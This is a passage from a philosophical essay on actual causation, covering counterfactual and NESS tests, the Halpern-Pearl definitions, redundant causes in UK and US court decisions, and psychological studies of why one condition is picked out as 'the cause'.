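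The adjusted test can still give the wrong result. Suppose the neuron behind Fred's insult also made his hand twitch, so that he spilled a drink on his boss's new suit. The boss was too distracted to hear the insult and fired Fred because of the suit. If a small miracle stops the neuron from firing, Fred neither insults his boss nor spills the drink, and he keeps his job. So the dismissal depends on the insult, even though the insult did not cause it.

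Something can also fail the test and still be a cause. The short circuit may have caused the fire even if the house would have burned anyway.

If Kment is right, the second premise describes how we find causes more than what they are, and even the search for them relies on an assumption about sufficiency. Our evidence for that assumption is weaker than it may seem. Kment mainly points out that we naturally think two cakes that taste different must have had different causes. As Steward reports, Anscombe observed that philosophers as different as Aristotle, Spinoza and Hobbes all linked causation with necessity, but she did not think their agreement showed they were right.

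Kment does not apply the assumption to chance events, and an example from Jonathan Schaffer shows why. Merlin aims a spell at the prince and the king, and Morgana aims one at the prince and the queen. A spell that works will turn both its targets into frogs at midnight. Each has an independent 50% chance of working, so the prince's chance of becoming a frog is 75%. At midnight the prince and the king become frogs but the queen does not, so only Merlin's spell worked. Each spell raised the prince's chance from 50% to 75%, so both were causes of the 75% chance, but only Merlin's was a cause of the transformation.

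Broadbent's *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* also gives sufficiency a larger role. On this account, C causes E only if C would not have occurred had E not occurred. For example, if Arthur had not fallen, Betty would not have tripped him. Taylor and Dennett treat that sentence as another way of stating causal sufficiency, so if Broadbent is right, every causal claim involves a kind of sufficiency. This requirement looks too strict in the case of the house fire, because if the house had not burned, perhaps the short circuit would still have happened and a sprinkler would have put out the flames.

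None of this restores the original worry about determinism, because Kment's assumption is about all the causes of an event taken together and doesn't imply that everything in a sufficient set is a cause. The state of the early universe may guarantee Kennedy's death, but we can't tell from that whether Oswald's shot caused it.

### Causes without counterfactuals

A different challenge is that we sometimes know what caused an event without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Maudlin's *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* argues for this using the world of short-range forces, in which only particle Q came close enough to particle P to make it move. Suppose the area is also full of devices that track Q and are ready to launch identical particles at P if Q leaves its path. We do not know how many devices there are or how they work, so we cannot say whether P would have moved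 without Q. But we still know that Q made P move, because none of the devices fired.

Maudlin agrees that P would have stayed at rest if Q had missed it and none of the devices had fired. But he points out that we have to know which things are possible causes before we can decide to hold the devices fixed, so the counterfactual can't explain how we identified the cause. We relied on Newton's law that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it.

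Maudlin also described the reverse case, in which we know all the counterfactuals but not the causes. Imagine a world of squares, each occupied or empty. The pattern in each three-by-three block determines whether its central square will be occupied at the next moment. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and someone chose the result for each by tossing a coin. Suppose two patterns differ only in the bottom middle square, and both lead to an occupied central square. If the pattern with the bottom middle square occupied occurs, we know that the central square would have been occupied next even if the bottom middle square had been empty, but we don't know whether the bottom middle square is one of the causes.

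The central square would have been occupied either way, which suggests that the bottom square is not a cause. But if this world has 512 separate laws, one for each complete pattern, the bottom square determines which law applies. On that view, the other pattern is like a backup cause of the same result. Maudlin concludes that laws are the "third factor" underlying both causal claims and counterfactuals. The particle case is more persuasive, because almost everyone will agree about Q, while someone committed to Lewis's theory could deny that the bottom square is a cause.

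The same reasoning applies to ordinary investigations. Maudlin thinks causes are easiest to identify when we can say how something behaves if left alone and what makes it depart from that behaviour. We don't expect a house to burn unless something ignites it. An investigator who traces the fire to the faulty wire can therefore name the cause without knowing whether someone was about to knock over the stove.

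This is a problem for the claim that causal judgments are mainly about necessity, but it does little to support the worry about determinism. The investigator does not need to know the complete state of the universe either. But Maudlin suspects that the laws of fundamental physics may not separate undisturbed behaviour from interference. If they don't, we may be able to say little more than that everything in an event's past light cone caused it, which returns us to Mill's view that the cause is the whole set of conditions.

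### Stability

Some dependences are much less stable than others. Woodward calls a dependence stable to the extent that it would still hold if the background conditions were different. Given dry curtains next to the wire and no sprinkler, the fire would still have depended on the short circuit if the walls had been another colour, the weather had been colder or the tenant had been out. The dependence would not have held if someone had moved the curtains, so it is stable across many changes but not all.

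Lewis gave an example at the other extreme, which Woodward later discussed. Someone writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. The other candidates go elsewhere, people marry who would otherwise never have met, and they have children who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, since the children would never have existed without it, but almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection. Lewis accepted that the letter was a cause of the deaths but denied that its author had killed anyone.

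Stability comes in degrees, so it cannot sharply separate causes from non-causes. But it does help explain why nobody traces Kennedy's death to the microscopic details of the early universe. Even if his death depended on one of those details, that dependence would have held only if almost everything else had been exactly as it was.

### Proportionality

A factor that makes a difference can also be described in too much or too little detail. In a 1992 paper, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so Yablo thought that the cause was the triangle's being red, not scarlet. "The triangle was coloured" would be too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a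 blue one. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes all the detail required for the effect and no more.

Jäger discusses an example in which the cause is described too generally. Someone greets a neighbour loudly, and the neighbour is startled. The neighbour would not have been startled without a greeting, but an ordinary greeting would not have startled them either. The loud greeting is therefore a more proportional cause than the greeting as such, even though the simple counterfactual is true of both.

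The right level of detail depends partly on the alternatives. If the experimenter had only scarlet and blue triangles, a triangle that was not scarlet would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. "Scarlet" would then pass the counterfactual test as well as "red" does. Philosophers disagree about whether a cause must be proportional or whether proportionality only makes for a better explanation. The second view seems more plausible, since it would be odd to deny that the triangle's scarlet colour had anything to do with the pecking. On either view, the complete state of the universe a second before the fire is too detailed to be a good answer to the experts' question. It includes the positions of particles on the other side of the world, and the house would still have burned if many of them had been elsewhere.

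### Several factors that each make the whole difference

Stability and proportionality help us choose better descriptions of causes, but they do not narrow the causes down to one. As the table of conditions showed, the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were each necessary in the circumstances. Changing any one of them would have prevented the whole fire, not just a third of it, so each factor makes the whole difference between the house burning and not burning.

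These claims are compatible because each involves a different alternative to the actual house. Repairing the wire, moving the curtains or installing a sprinkler would each have prevented the fire on its own. The experts' counterfactual therefore supports calling the short circuit a cause of the fire, but not the only cause. The full combination also passes the test, since the house would not have burned if any of the three factors had been missing.

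## Joint and redundant causes

Some outcomes, unlike the house fire, have more causes than were needed to produce them. In one of Mackie's examples, a firing squad shoots a man and two bullets go through his heart at the same moment. Suppose either bullet would have killed him by itself. His death would then be overdetermined, meaning that two or more complete sufficient conditions were present and the causal process from each reached the outcome.

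In preemption, one factor produces the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been.

Determinism does not make every event overdetermined. In a deterministic world, the complete state of the world the day before guarantees the man's death, and so do the bullets together with the surrounding conditions. But the earlier state guarantees the death through the shooting, whereas neither bullet kills him through the other.

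### How the counterfactual test fails

Lawyers call the simple counterfactual test the "but-for" test: one event caused another only if the other would not have happened but for the first. Applied to the firing squad, it goes wrong as follows:

1. If we take away one bullet, the other still kills the man, so his death does not depend on the bullet we removed.
2. The same is true whichever bullet we take away.
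3. By the but-for test, neither bullet caused his death.
4. But if we take away both bullets, he lives.

The test gives the same results for the rocks. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's would still have done so. Yet hardly anyone doubts who broke the bottle, while many people are unsure what to say about the bullets. The test therefore misses an obvious cause and does not distinguish the two kinds of case.

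We could treat the two bullets together as one candidate cause, called a plural cause. The pair passes the test only if "without the pair" means "with neither bullet". If it meant only that the soldiers did not both fire, one bullet might remain and the man would still die. But Suzy's and Billy's throws also pass as a pair, since the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown, even though Billy's rock never touched it. So we cannot simply apply the test to combinations whenever it fails for single factors.

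Lewis's chains of dependence help when something stops the backup cause early. Suppose Billy only stands ready, and puts his rock down once he sees that Suzy's throw is on target. From then on, the shattering depends on the flight of Suzy's rock, which depends on her throw. If Billy has already thrown, the shattering never comes to depend on the flight of Suzy's rock, because his own rock is on its way until the bottle breaks.

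Another reply is that the actual shattering did depend on Suzy, because Billy's rock would have caused a slightly later shattering, which would have been a different event. But if such small differences make a different event, far too many things become causes. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the example of a heavy bystander whose gravity very slightly alters the paths of the molecules that poison a sultan, though nobody would say that the bystander helped to kill him.

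### Necessary after the fact

Mackie's answer relies on the fourth claim in his analysis, that no complete set lacking the cause was present. He called a factor that meets this requirement necessary *post factum*, or after the fact, a term he adapted from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau. Other sets that would have been complete if things had gone differently do not matter.

Checking whether each possible cause's set of conditions was complete resolves many cases with backups. Suppose Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others to do it. The backup plan required Smith and Jones not to act, so its set of conditions was never complete. Their act was therefore necessary after the fact, meaning that no other complete set was present, although the crime would have happened anyway. The same reasoning applies when Suzy and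 Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Billy's set was incomplete because it required the bottle to be in place when his rock arrived.

Mackie also discussed Scriven's case of a man whose excitement and poor constitution at 4:00 p.m. are enough to cause a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00. An unrelated heart attack at 4:50 kills him at 5:00 instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it removed something the stroke needed, so only the set of conditions containing the heart attack was complete. If it did not prevent the stroke, the case is like that of the two bullets.

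In the bullet case, two sets of conditions are complete, and neither bullet belongs to both. The condition necessary after the fact is that at least one of the bullets struck the man's heart. If we apply Mackie's requirement strictly, neither bullet is a cause by itself, and only the pair can be. He thought this fitted our hesitation about such cases, since the ordinary concept of a cause "does not deal clearly" with them. But he also said that we were free to adopt a rule under which each bullet caused the death.

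The argument for treating the two bullets together as the cause is that only the pair made a difference to whether the man lived. But each bullet also entered the heart and destroyed it, exactly as it would have done alone, which is a reason to count each one separately. It is also hard to see how two bullets could kill someone together if neither contributed to killing him. I think this objection is too strong to ignore, but it shows only that each bullet contributed, not that each deserves to be called "the cause".

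### Strevens's repair and the NESS test

In 1965 Mackie counted Smith and Jones's act as a cause of the crime. According to Strevens, Mackie denied in his 1974 book that such an act caused the result and called it only a "producing" cause, a label that would also fit the heavy bystander. Strevens thinks this was a mistake, because Mackie's analysis already handled backup causes.

In Strevens's version, a cause is a non-redundant part of at least one set of true conditions that guarantees the outcome. Suppose a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it, while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he misses. One such set includes how the prince threw the ball, where the jar was, the fact that nothing interfered, and the relevant laws, but nothing about the mother. If we remove his throw from this set, the remaining conditions no longer guarantee that the jar breaks, so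 his throw is a cause.

A counterfactual test supposes that the throw did not happen, in which case the mother acts. Strevens instead deletes the throw from the description and checks what still follows. Longer sets that mention the mother's plan don't matter, because the throw only has to be needed in one set.

The case is harder when the backup also helps. The prince's throw is off target and the mother's is accurate, but the balls collide in mid-air. Hers flies away, and his bounces into the jar and breaks it. Any set of conditions that explains how his ball hit the jar has to include her throw. His throw is still needed in the set, even though hers would have broken the jar without it. Her throw guarantees a broken jar only if nothing interferes with her ball. Since his ball did interfere, and every condition in the set has to be true, the set cannot include the condition that nothing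 interfered.

On this version, both bullets are causes, because each belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. Strevens also suggests a refinement that explains why this answer feels slightly wrong. If we remove every unnecessary detail, including each bullet's exact path, the two sets reduce to one description that fits either bullet, namely that a bullet struck the heart and destroyed it. The bullets are then not separate causes, since there is only one description, and not a joint cause, since it includes only one bullet.

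This answer captures the hesitation well, but it would be a strange verdict for a court, which would learn that a bullet killed the man but not who fired it. The answer also seems to depend on how similar the causes are. In another of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Lightning and cigarettes start fires in different ways, so it is less clear that one description would cover both.

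Strevens's other change is meant to exclude the Manchester hooters. He requires each condition in the set to describe something that influenced the outcome, a law by which it did so, or a background condition that the law needed. The sound of the hooters does not reach London, so the requirement excludes them. It works in a deterministic world, unlike Mackie's appeal to what was already fixed, but it takes causal influence for granted.

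Legal scholars have a similar test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the main idea, which Richard Wright developed in 1985 and named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor passes if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that factor. Each bullet passes, and so does Suzy's throw. Billy's throw fails because his set would have to include an intact bottle when his rock arrived, and the bottle was already broken.

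Applying the NESS test requires deciding how finely to divide the conditions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes two companies that dump pollutant into a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies were needed, and if it takes 50, either was enough. If it takes 80, A was enough alone but B was not. B still passes the NESS test if a set of conditions may contain just 30 of A's kilograms, because those 30 reach 80 only when combined with B's 60. If a set can include A's pollution only as a whole, B is redundant. Halpern notes that the typical aim in law is to count B as a contributor.

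### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach, which keeps the counterfactual test but lets us apply it in adjusted circumstances. They represent a case by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on others. In all versions of their definition, a candidate has to meet three conditions to be an actual cause, which is their term for a singular cause:

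- The candidate and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the candidate would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables set to chosen values.
- The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" cannot be the cause of a fire.

The versions differ over which values we may choose for the other variables. The original (2001) and updated (2005) definitions allow values that the variables did not actually have. For example, we can suppose that Billy did not throw, in which case whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Suzy throws.

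This would also make Billy a cause, since we could imagine that Suzy did not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. They also required that restoring the candidate cause must bring back the outcome, even if we hold other variables at their actual values. If Billy throws and Suzy does not, but we hold fixed that his rock did not hit, the bottle survives, so Billy fails this condition.

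Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler and needs no extra condition to rule out Billy's throw. We may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. To test Suzy's throw, we remove it while holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. Nothing hits the bottle, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, then no matter what else we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still hits, so his throw is not a cause.

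An example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows why it helps to keep imagined changes close to what happened. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The updated definition also requires the prisoner to die when only some of those changes are made. If the only change is that C does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. The modified definition excludes the case in which B shoots.

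In cases of overdetermination, the modified definition counts the factors together as the cause. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. Removing either one while holding the other fixed would not prevent the fire. Removing both would, so the pair is the cause and each member is "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that his definition distinguishes these two cases, though he also sees an advantage in how the earlier definitions call each factor a cause in both.

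The answer also depends on the variables in the model. Suppose we add one for whether the match burned the forest without lightning, which it actually did not. If we hold that fixed and remove the lightning, the forest survives. The lightning is then a cause by itself, and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who adds only this variable wants to know only whether the lightning was responsible. A critic could reply that the match did just as much as before. Maudlin's objection to counterfactual theories also applies here, since we seem to know, before choosing what to hold fixed, that Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

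### An 11–0 vote

Voting illustrates the difference between the definitions. Suppose a proposal needs six votes to pass, and all eleven voters support it. No single vote made a difference, because the proposal would still have passed 10–1 if one person had voted against it.

Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, each voter is a cause. To test one voter, we imagine that five of the others voted against the proposal. It then passes 6–5, but fails 5–6 if the voter being tested also votes against it.

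Under the modified definition, we cannot change those five votes while testing only one voter as the cause. Every vote we change must be part of the candidate cause. Changing five votes leaves a 6–5 majority, but changing six defeats the proposal. So any set of six voters is a cause, and each voter is part of such a set. There are 462 ways to choose six people from eleven, so the result has 462 causes.

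The table compares these answers with those of the other tests, applied to single factors.

| Test | Two bullets | Suzy's and Billy's rocks | 11–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither | Neither | No voter |
| Mackie's "necessary after the fact" | Neither | Suzy's | No voter |
| NESS | Each | Suzy's | Each voter |
| Earlier Halpern-Pearl | Each | Suzy's | Each voter |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Each is part of a cause | Suzy's | Each voter is part of many causes |

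Calling each voter a cause fits how people usually speak about shared efforts. Someone who voted for the proposal can say they helped to pass it, even if the vote was unanimous. But this treats the voters in a unanimous result the same as the six in a 6–5 majority, although each of those six votes was decisive. A measure of degrees of responsibility could capture this difference.

The earlier definitions can also count too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. If eight of A's voters had chosen C instead, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one B supporter switching to C would then have made A and C tie. The earlier definitions therefore count that supporter's vote for B as a cause of A's victory. On the modified definition, the causes are sets of eight of A's voters. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability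 of Causation* (2014) also reports Livengood's point that nobody says Nader lost because of Gore, yet a simple model makes Gore's voters causes of Nader's defeat.

With the modified definition, we can identify exactly what would have had to change and see how secure the result was. But no group of six is more important than another, and each voter belongs to 252 of the 462 groups. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) instead consider every possible state of the variables, not just one imagined set of changes. If we give all combinations of the other ten votes equal weight, one vote in favour raises the chance of passing from 50% to about 62%, and six votes raise it to 100%. This makes a single vote relevant without our having to choose which five others to change, but the calculation relies on many combinations that nobody thought likely.

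Much of the disagreement is about words. Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes on his definition. Sander Beckers compared the definitions in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) and found that, if we count parts of causes as causes, the updated and modified versions disagree on only three of Halpern's examples. Two are the three-candidate election and the polluters who needed 80 kilograms. The other is a lamp that lights when at least two of its three switches are in the same position. Two switches match and the third does not, but the third is still a cause under the updated definition because it could have matched if another switch had moved. The modified definition excludes it, which seems right. Whether we call an individual voter a cause or part of a cause, the modified definition is better at excluding factors that contributed nothing.

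### Courts and the but-for test

Courts have to decide whether a person's contribution counts as a cause when it was one of many. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination "because of" sex. It applied the but-for test and stressed that an event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both. Similarly, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would have kept a woman attracted to men, has fired him partly because of his sex. The employer cannot avoid liability by naming another factor that also contributed.

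*Bostock* rejects the idea that a cause must be the only cause, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If an employer had two reasons for firing someone and either alone would have been enough, neither passes the but-for test. US employment law has a separate rule for some of these cases, which requires only that sex was a "motivating factor".

The UK Supreme Court dealt with redundant causes in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Many businesses were insured against losses from cases of a notifiable disease within a certain distance of the business, typically 25 miles. In March 2020, the government restricted businesses in response to COVID-19 cases across the country. Insurers argued that the restrictions would have come even without the cases near any particular business, so those cases had not caused its losses.

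The court rejected this argument, using the example of twenty people who together push a bus over a cliff when only 13 or 14 were needed. No single push was necessary or sufficient. If every cause had to pass the but-for test, nobody's push would have caused the bus to fall, which the court considered absurd. The example has the same structure as the 11–0 vote, and the court concluded, as the NESS test does, that each push was a cause.

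The court treated each case of illness as a "separate and equally effective cause" of the restrictions, in the words of the *Arch* headnote. A business needed to show only that at least one case had occurred within the insured area before the government acted. The insurers had also suggested considering the cases together, so that the far more numerous cases outside the area would count as the dominant cause. The court found this kind of weighing unworkable and unreasonable.

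The judges in *Arch* also overruled an earlier decision about a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans. The insurer had avoided paying for losses that the hotel would have suffered anyway because of the damage to the city. Lord Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators who accepted the insurer's argument, and Lord Hamblen had upheld their decision on appeal. The two of them wrote the main judgment in *Arch*.

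*Arch* is good evidence that something can fail the but-for test and still be what people call a cause, but it is partly a decision about contracts. The court asked what the parties could reasonably have intended, and thought it would defeat the purpose of the insurance if uninsured cases of disease elsewhere cancelled the cover for local ones. In 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed insurers' appeals over policies that covered disease at the business premises, according to Estates Gazette's *London International Exhibition Centre plc v Allianz Insurance plc and others*. In an article summarised by Level 27 Chambers, Benjamin Teng and Hannah Williams argue from the two decisions that one occurrence among many can be a factual cause of a loss that would have happened without it.

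The but-for test still decides other cases. In *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a council did not have to pay for the lost value of land invaded by Japanese knotweed. The plant had spread there naturally before the council breached its duty, and the owner could not show that the land would have kept its value but for the breach. The result is consistent with *Arch* because the earlier spread had already lowered the value. The council's breach therefore resembles Billy's rock, which arrived after the bottle had broken.

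## Causal selection, or why one condition is called the cause

The court in *Arch* refused to rank the causes of the restrictions, but people routinely rank causes in everyday life. If lightning strikes a forest full of dry leaves and a fire starts, nearly everyone will say that the lightning caused it, although the fire would not have happened without the leaves either. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "causal selection" for calling one relevant factor "the cause" and the others background conditions.

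### Whether all causes are equal

Lewis set selection aside as "invidious discrimination" because he was asking what makes something one of the causes at all. He noted that we may single out causes that are abnormal, that people can control, that we consider good or bad, or that we just want to talk about. On his theory, the fire depends on both the leaves and the lightning, so both are causes. Bebb and Beebee call this view egalitarianism in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. An egalitarian calls each condition a cause, whereas Mill reserved the word for the whole set of conditions.

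Hart and Honoré, whose idea led to the NESS test, argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that there is a principle behind the distinction between causes and mere conditions. In their view, we ordinarily call something a cause if it interferes with the normal course of events or is a deliberate human act. Mere conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, are part of that normal course. What is normal can vary with the circumstances and the inquiry. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory where staff take care to keep oxygen out, the oxygen may be the cause. When a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips, his wife may blame the parsnips, while his doctor blames the ulcer.

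In a well-known thought experiment, lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare. Forest rangers investigate a fire on Earth while scientists on Venus watch it through a telescope. The rangers would presumably say that lightning caused the fire, and the Venusians would say that oxygen did. Mackie could reply that the two groups have different causal fields and so are answering different questions. Lewis could say that both factors were causes and that each group mentions the one it finds surprising. As Bebb and Beebee remark, the Venusians' judgments can't be tested, but psychologists have tested the causal judgments of many real people.

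### The pen study

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 undergraduates a short story in which the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. The students tended to agree that Professor Smith caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although the problem depended on both of them taking pens.

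Eighteen students is a small sample, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later papers that found the same effect, many using other stories. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, review several variations. When the department let professors take pens too, people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were not allowed to but always did. People still tended to name the professor, whose act was more common than the assistant's but broke the rule. In a study about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposite moral views also disagreed about what had caused what.

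Frequency also matters, as the lightning and the leaves suggest, so researchers often use "normal" to cover both what usually happens and what the rules allow. The results so far fit Hart and Honoré's view, but they would also make sense if people simply wanted to blame the professor.

### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not involve blame. They suggested that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened. Sometimes people imagine the cause absent and check whether the effect would have been absent too. At other times they imagine it present, let the other factors vary, and check whether the effect would still occur. The more normal the cause is, the more often they imagine it present. This gives each cause a score:

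score = P × sufficiency + (1 − P) × necessity

P is the probability that someone imagines the cause present, which is higher for common and permitted things than for rare and forbidden ones. Necessity is the probability that the effect would not occur if the cause were absent and the other factors stayed as they actually were. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect would occur if the cause were present and the other factors varied as they normally do. None of this conflicts with determinism, because P describes what people imagine, not whether events happen by chance.

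Suppose that lightning strikes on 10% of occasions, dry leaves are present on 90%, and a fire needs both. Lightning then has a sufficiency of 0.9, because there are usually leaves for it to ignite, while the leaves have a sufficiency of only 0.1. Both have a necessity of 1. Now suppose, unrealistically, that either could start a fire alone and that both were present. Removing one would not have prevented the fire, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

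| Case | Factor | P × sufficiency + (1 − P) × necessity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Lightning | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 | **0.99** |
| Both needed | Dry leaves | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 | **0.19** |
| Either enough | Lightning | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | **0.10** |
| Either enough | Dry leaves | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | **0.90** |

When both factors are needed, the less normal one gets the higher score, which psychologists call abnormal inflation. When either factor alone is enough, the less normal one gets the lower score, which they call abnormal deflation.

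The model also explains why the rating of one cause can depend on how normal another is. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Kominsky and others, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice is high enough. The coin lands heads, the dice total 12, and Alex wins. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin if he had needed a 12 than if he had needed at least a 3. The model gives the coin a score of about 0.51 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, because heads would seldom have been enough if the dice also had to total 12. When either the coin or the dice could win the game, the required total made no difference to people's ratings of the coin, and the model gives the coin a score of 0.5 in both cases.

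Nobody had yet looked for abnormal deflation, so Icard and colleagues ran two experiments with 480 recruits each. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector needs two people to set it off, and others that one is enough. The researchers also varied whether Billy had permission to be there. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment used unlikely events in place of broken rules. The table shows the average ratings, excluding participants who misunderstood the stories.

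| Experiment | Both needed: abnormal cause | Both needed: normal cause | Either enough: abnormal cause | Either enough: normal cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules (426 people) | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely events (370 people) | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Blame alone cannot easily explain these results. Someone who wanted to blame Billy for entering without permission should have rated him higher even when one person was enough to set off the detector, but people rated him lower. Blame may still have some influence. When both people were needed, breaking a rule raised the ratings least in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because participants did not want to give a wrongdoer credit. The experiments tested only the pattern of ratings, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that people really imagine alternatives at random.

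### The effect-size model

Quillien, in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed a rival model, which Quillien and Christopher Lucas developed further in 2023. It also assumes that people imagine alternatives, but it measures how strongly the cause and the effect go together across all of them. In simple cases this is the ordinary correlation, which is 1 if two things always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. If a fire needs both C and another factor A, and these occur independently, the correlation between C and the fire is:

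√[P(A) × (1 − P(C)) ÷ (1 − P(A) × P(C))]

For lightning the correlation is √(0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.91), or about 0.94, and for dry leaves it is √(0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.91), or about 0.10. If either factor is enough, the two figures swap. So in each case the models make the same prediction about which factor people will select. Quillien uses correlation on the grounds that people look for causes that would produce the effect in many circumstances, not only in the actual ones.

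The two models make different predictions when either of two events is enough for an outcome. In a 2019 study by Adam Morris and others, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes, and the researchers varied the share of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100%. When one winning ball was enough, people rated a draw as more of a cause if the other box had fewer winning balls. The effect-size model predicts this, whereas the necessity-sufficiency model predicts the same rating however many winning balls the other box has. But the effect was weak and came mostly from cases in which the other box had only winning balls. The best versions of the two models fitted these ratings about equally well, while the effect-size model did better when Joe needed both balls.

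Quillien admits that the model handles preemption poorly. It treats Billy's rock as partly responsible for breaking the bottle, because his throw would have made a difference in some of the imagined cases. The later version keeps the imagined cases closer to what happened. Each factor has a fixed chance of keeping its actual value, and otherwise people imagine a new value based on how often the factor normally occurs.

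Quillien and Lucas tested this version with three urns of 20 balls each. The first contains one coloured ball, the second 10 and the third 19. A player draws one ball from each urn and wins with at least two coloured balls. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the highest rating to the draw from the second urn, rather than to the rarest or most common draw. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward thinks this has a simpler explanation. People could first pick the most likely way to win, which is with coloured balls from the second and third urns, and then choose the less likely of those two draws.

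### Selecting a combination

In these studies, people judged only single factors. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, in *Plural causes*, asked whether people can also select a combination, as when someone says that the dry season and the strong wind caused a fire to spread. People might rate such a combination by adding or averaging their ratings of its members, or they might treat it as a candidate in its own right.

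Both models can handle the second possibility by treating "A and B" as one factor, present only when both A and B are. Suppose someone gets a stomach ache whenever they eat at least two of cheese, cake and pie, and today they ate all three. They eat cake 80% of the time and, independently, pie 10% of the time. To score "the cake and the pie" on the necessity-sufficiency model, we imagine that they did not eat both, which has a probability of 0.92. They would usually have eaten one of them with the cheese and been ill anyway. They would have avoided the stomach ache only by eating neither, which has a probability of 0.18, so the pair's necessity is 0.18 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.20. Its sufficiency is 1 and its probability is 0.08, so its score is 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.20, or about 0.26.

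The first experiment used the three urns again. The next table shows how strongly each draw or pair of draws correlates with winning when we give no extra weight to what the player actually drew.

| Coloured ball drawn from | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|
| First urn (5% coloured) | 0.22 |
| Second urn (50%) | 0.91 |
| Third urn (95%) | 0.22 |
| First and second | 0.16 |
| First and third | 0.22 |
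| Second and third | 0.95 |

If people averaged the single draws, they would give the same rating to both pairs that include the second urn. If they assessed each pair as a unit, they would rate the pair of second and third urns far higher than the pair of first and second urns.

Konuk and colleagues analysed the answers of 356 people, who watched a player called John draw three coloured balls from urns and then rated explanations of his win from 1 to 9. People rated the second and third urns together clearly higher than the first and second together, as both models predict for pairs treated as units. Averaging the ratings of single urns predicts equal ratings for these two pairs, because the ratings of the first and third urns did not differ significantly. But people also rated the first and second urns together above the first and third, which neither model predicts. Woodward's explanation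 does not predict this either, since drawing from the first and third urns is the likelier way to win.

People in this experiment also tended to rate pairs above single draws, more than the models predicted. They may have preferred longer explanations because these contain more information about what happened. The second experiment, with 311 people, shows that people do not always have this preference. John now draws from four urns and wins if he gets purple balls from both A and B or yellow balls from both C and D. His chances of drawing a coloured ball are 70% from A, 10% from B, 20% from C and 90% from D.

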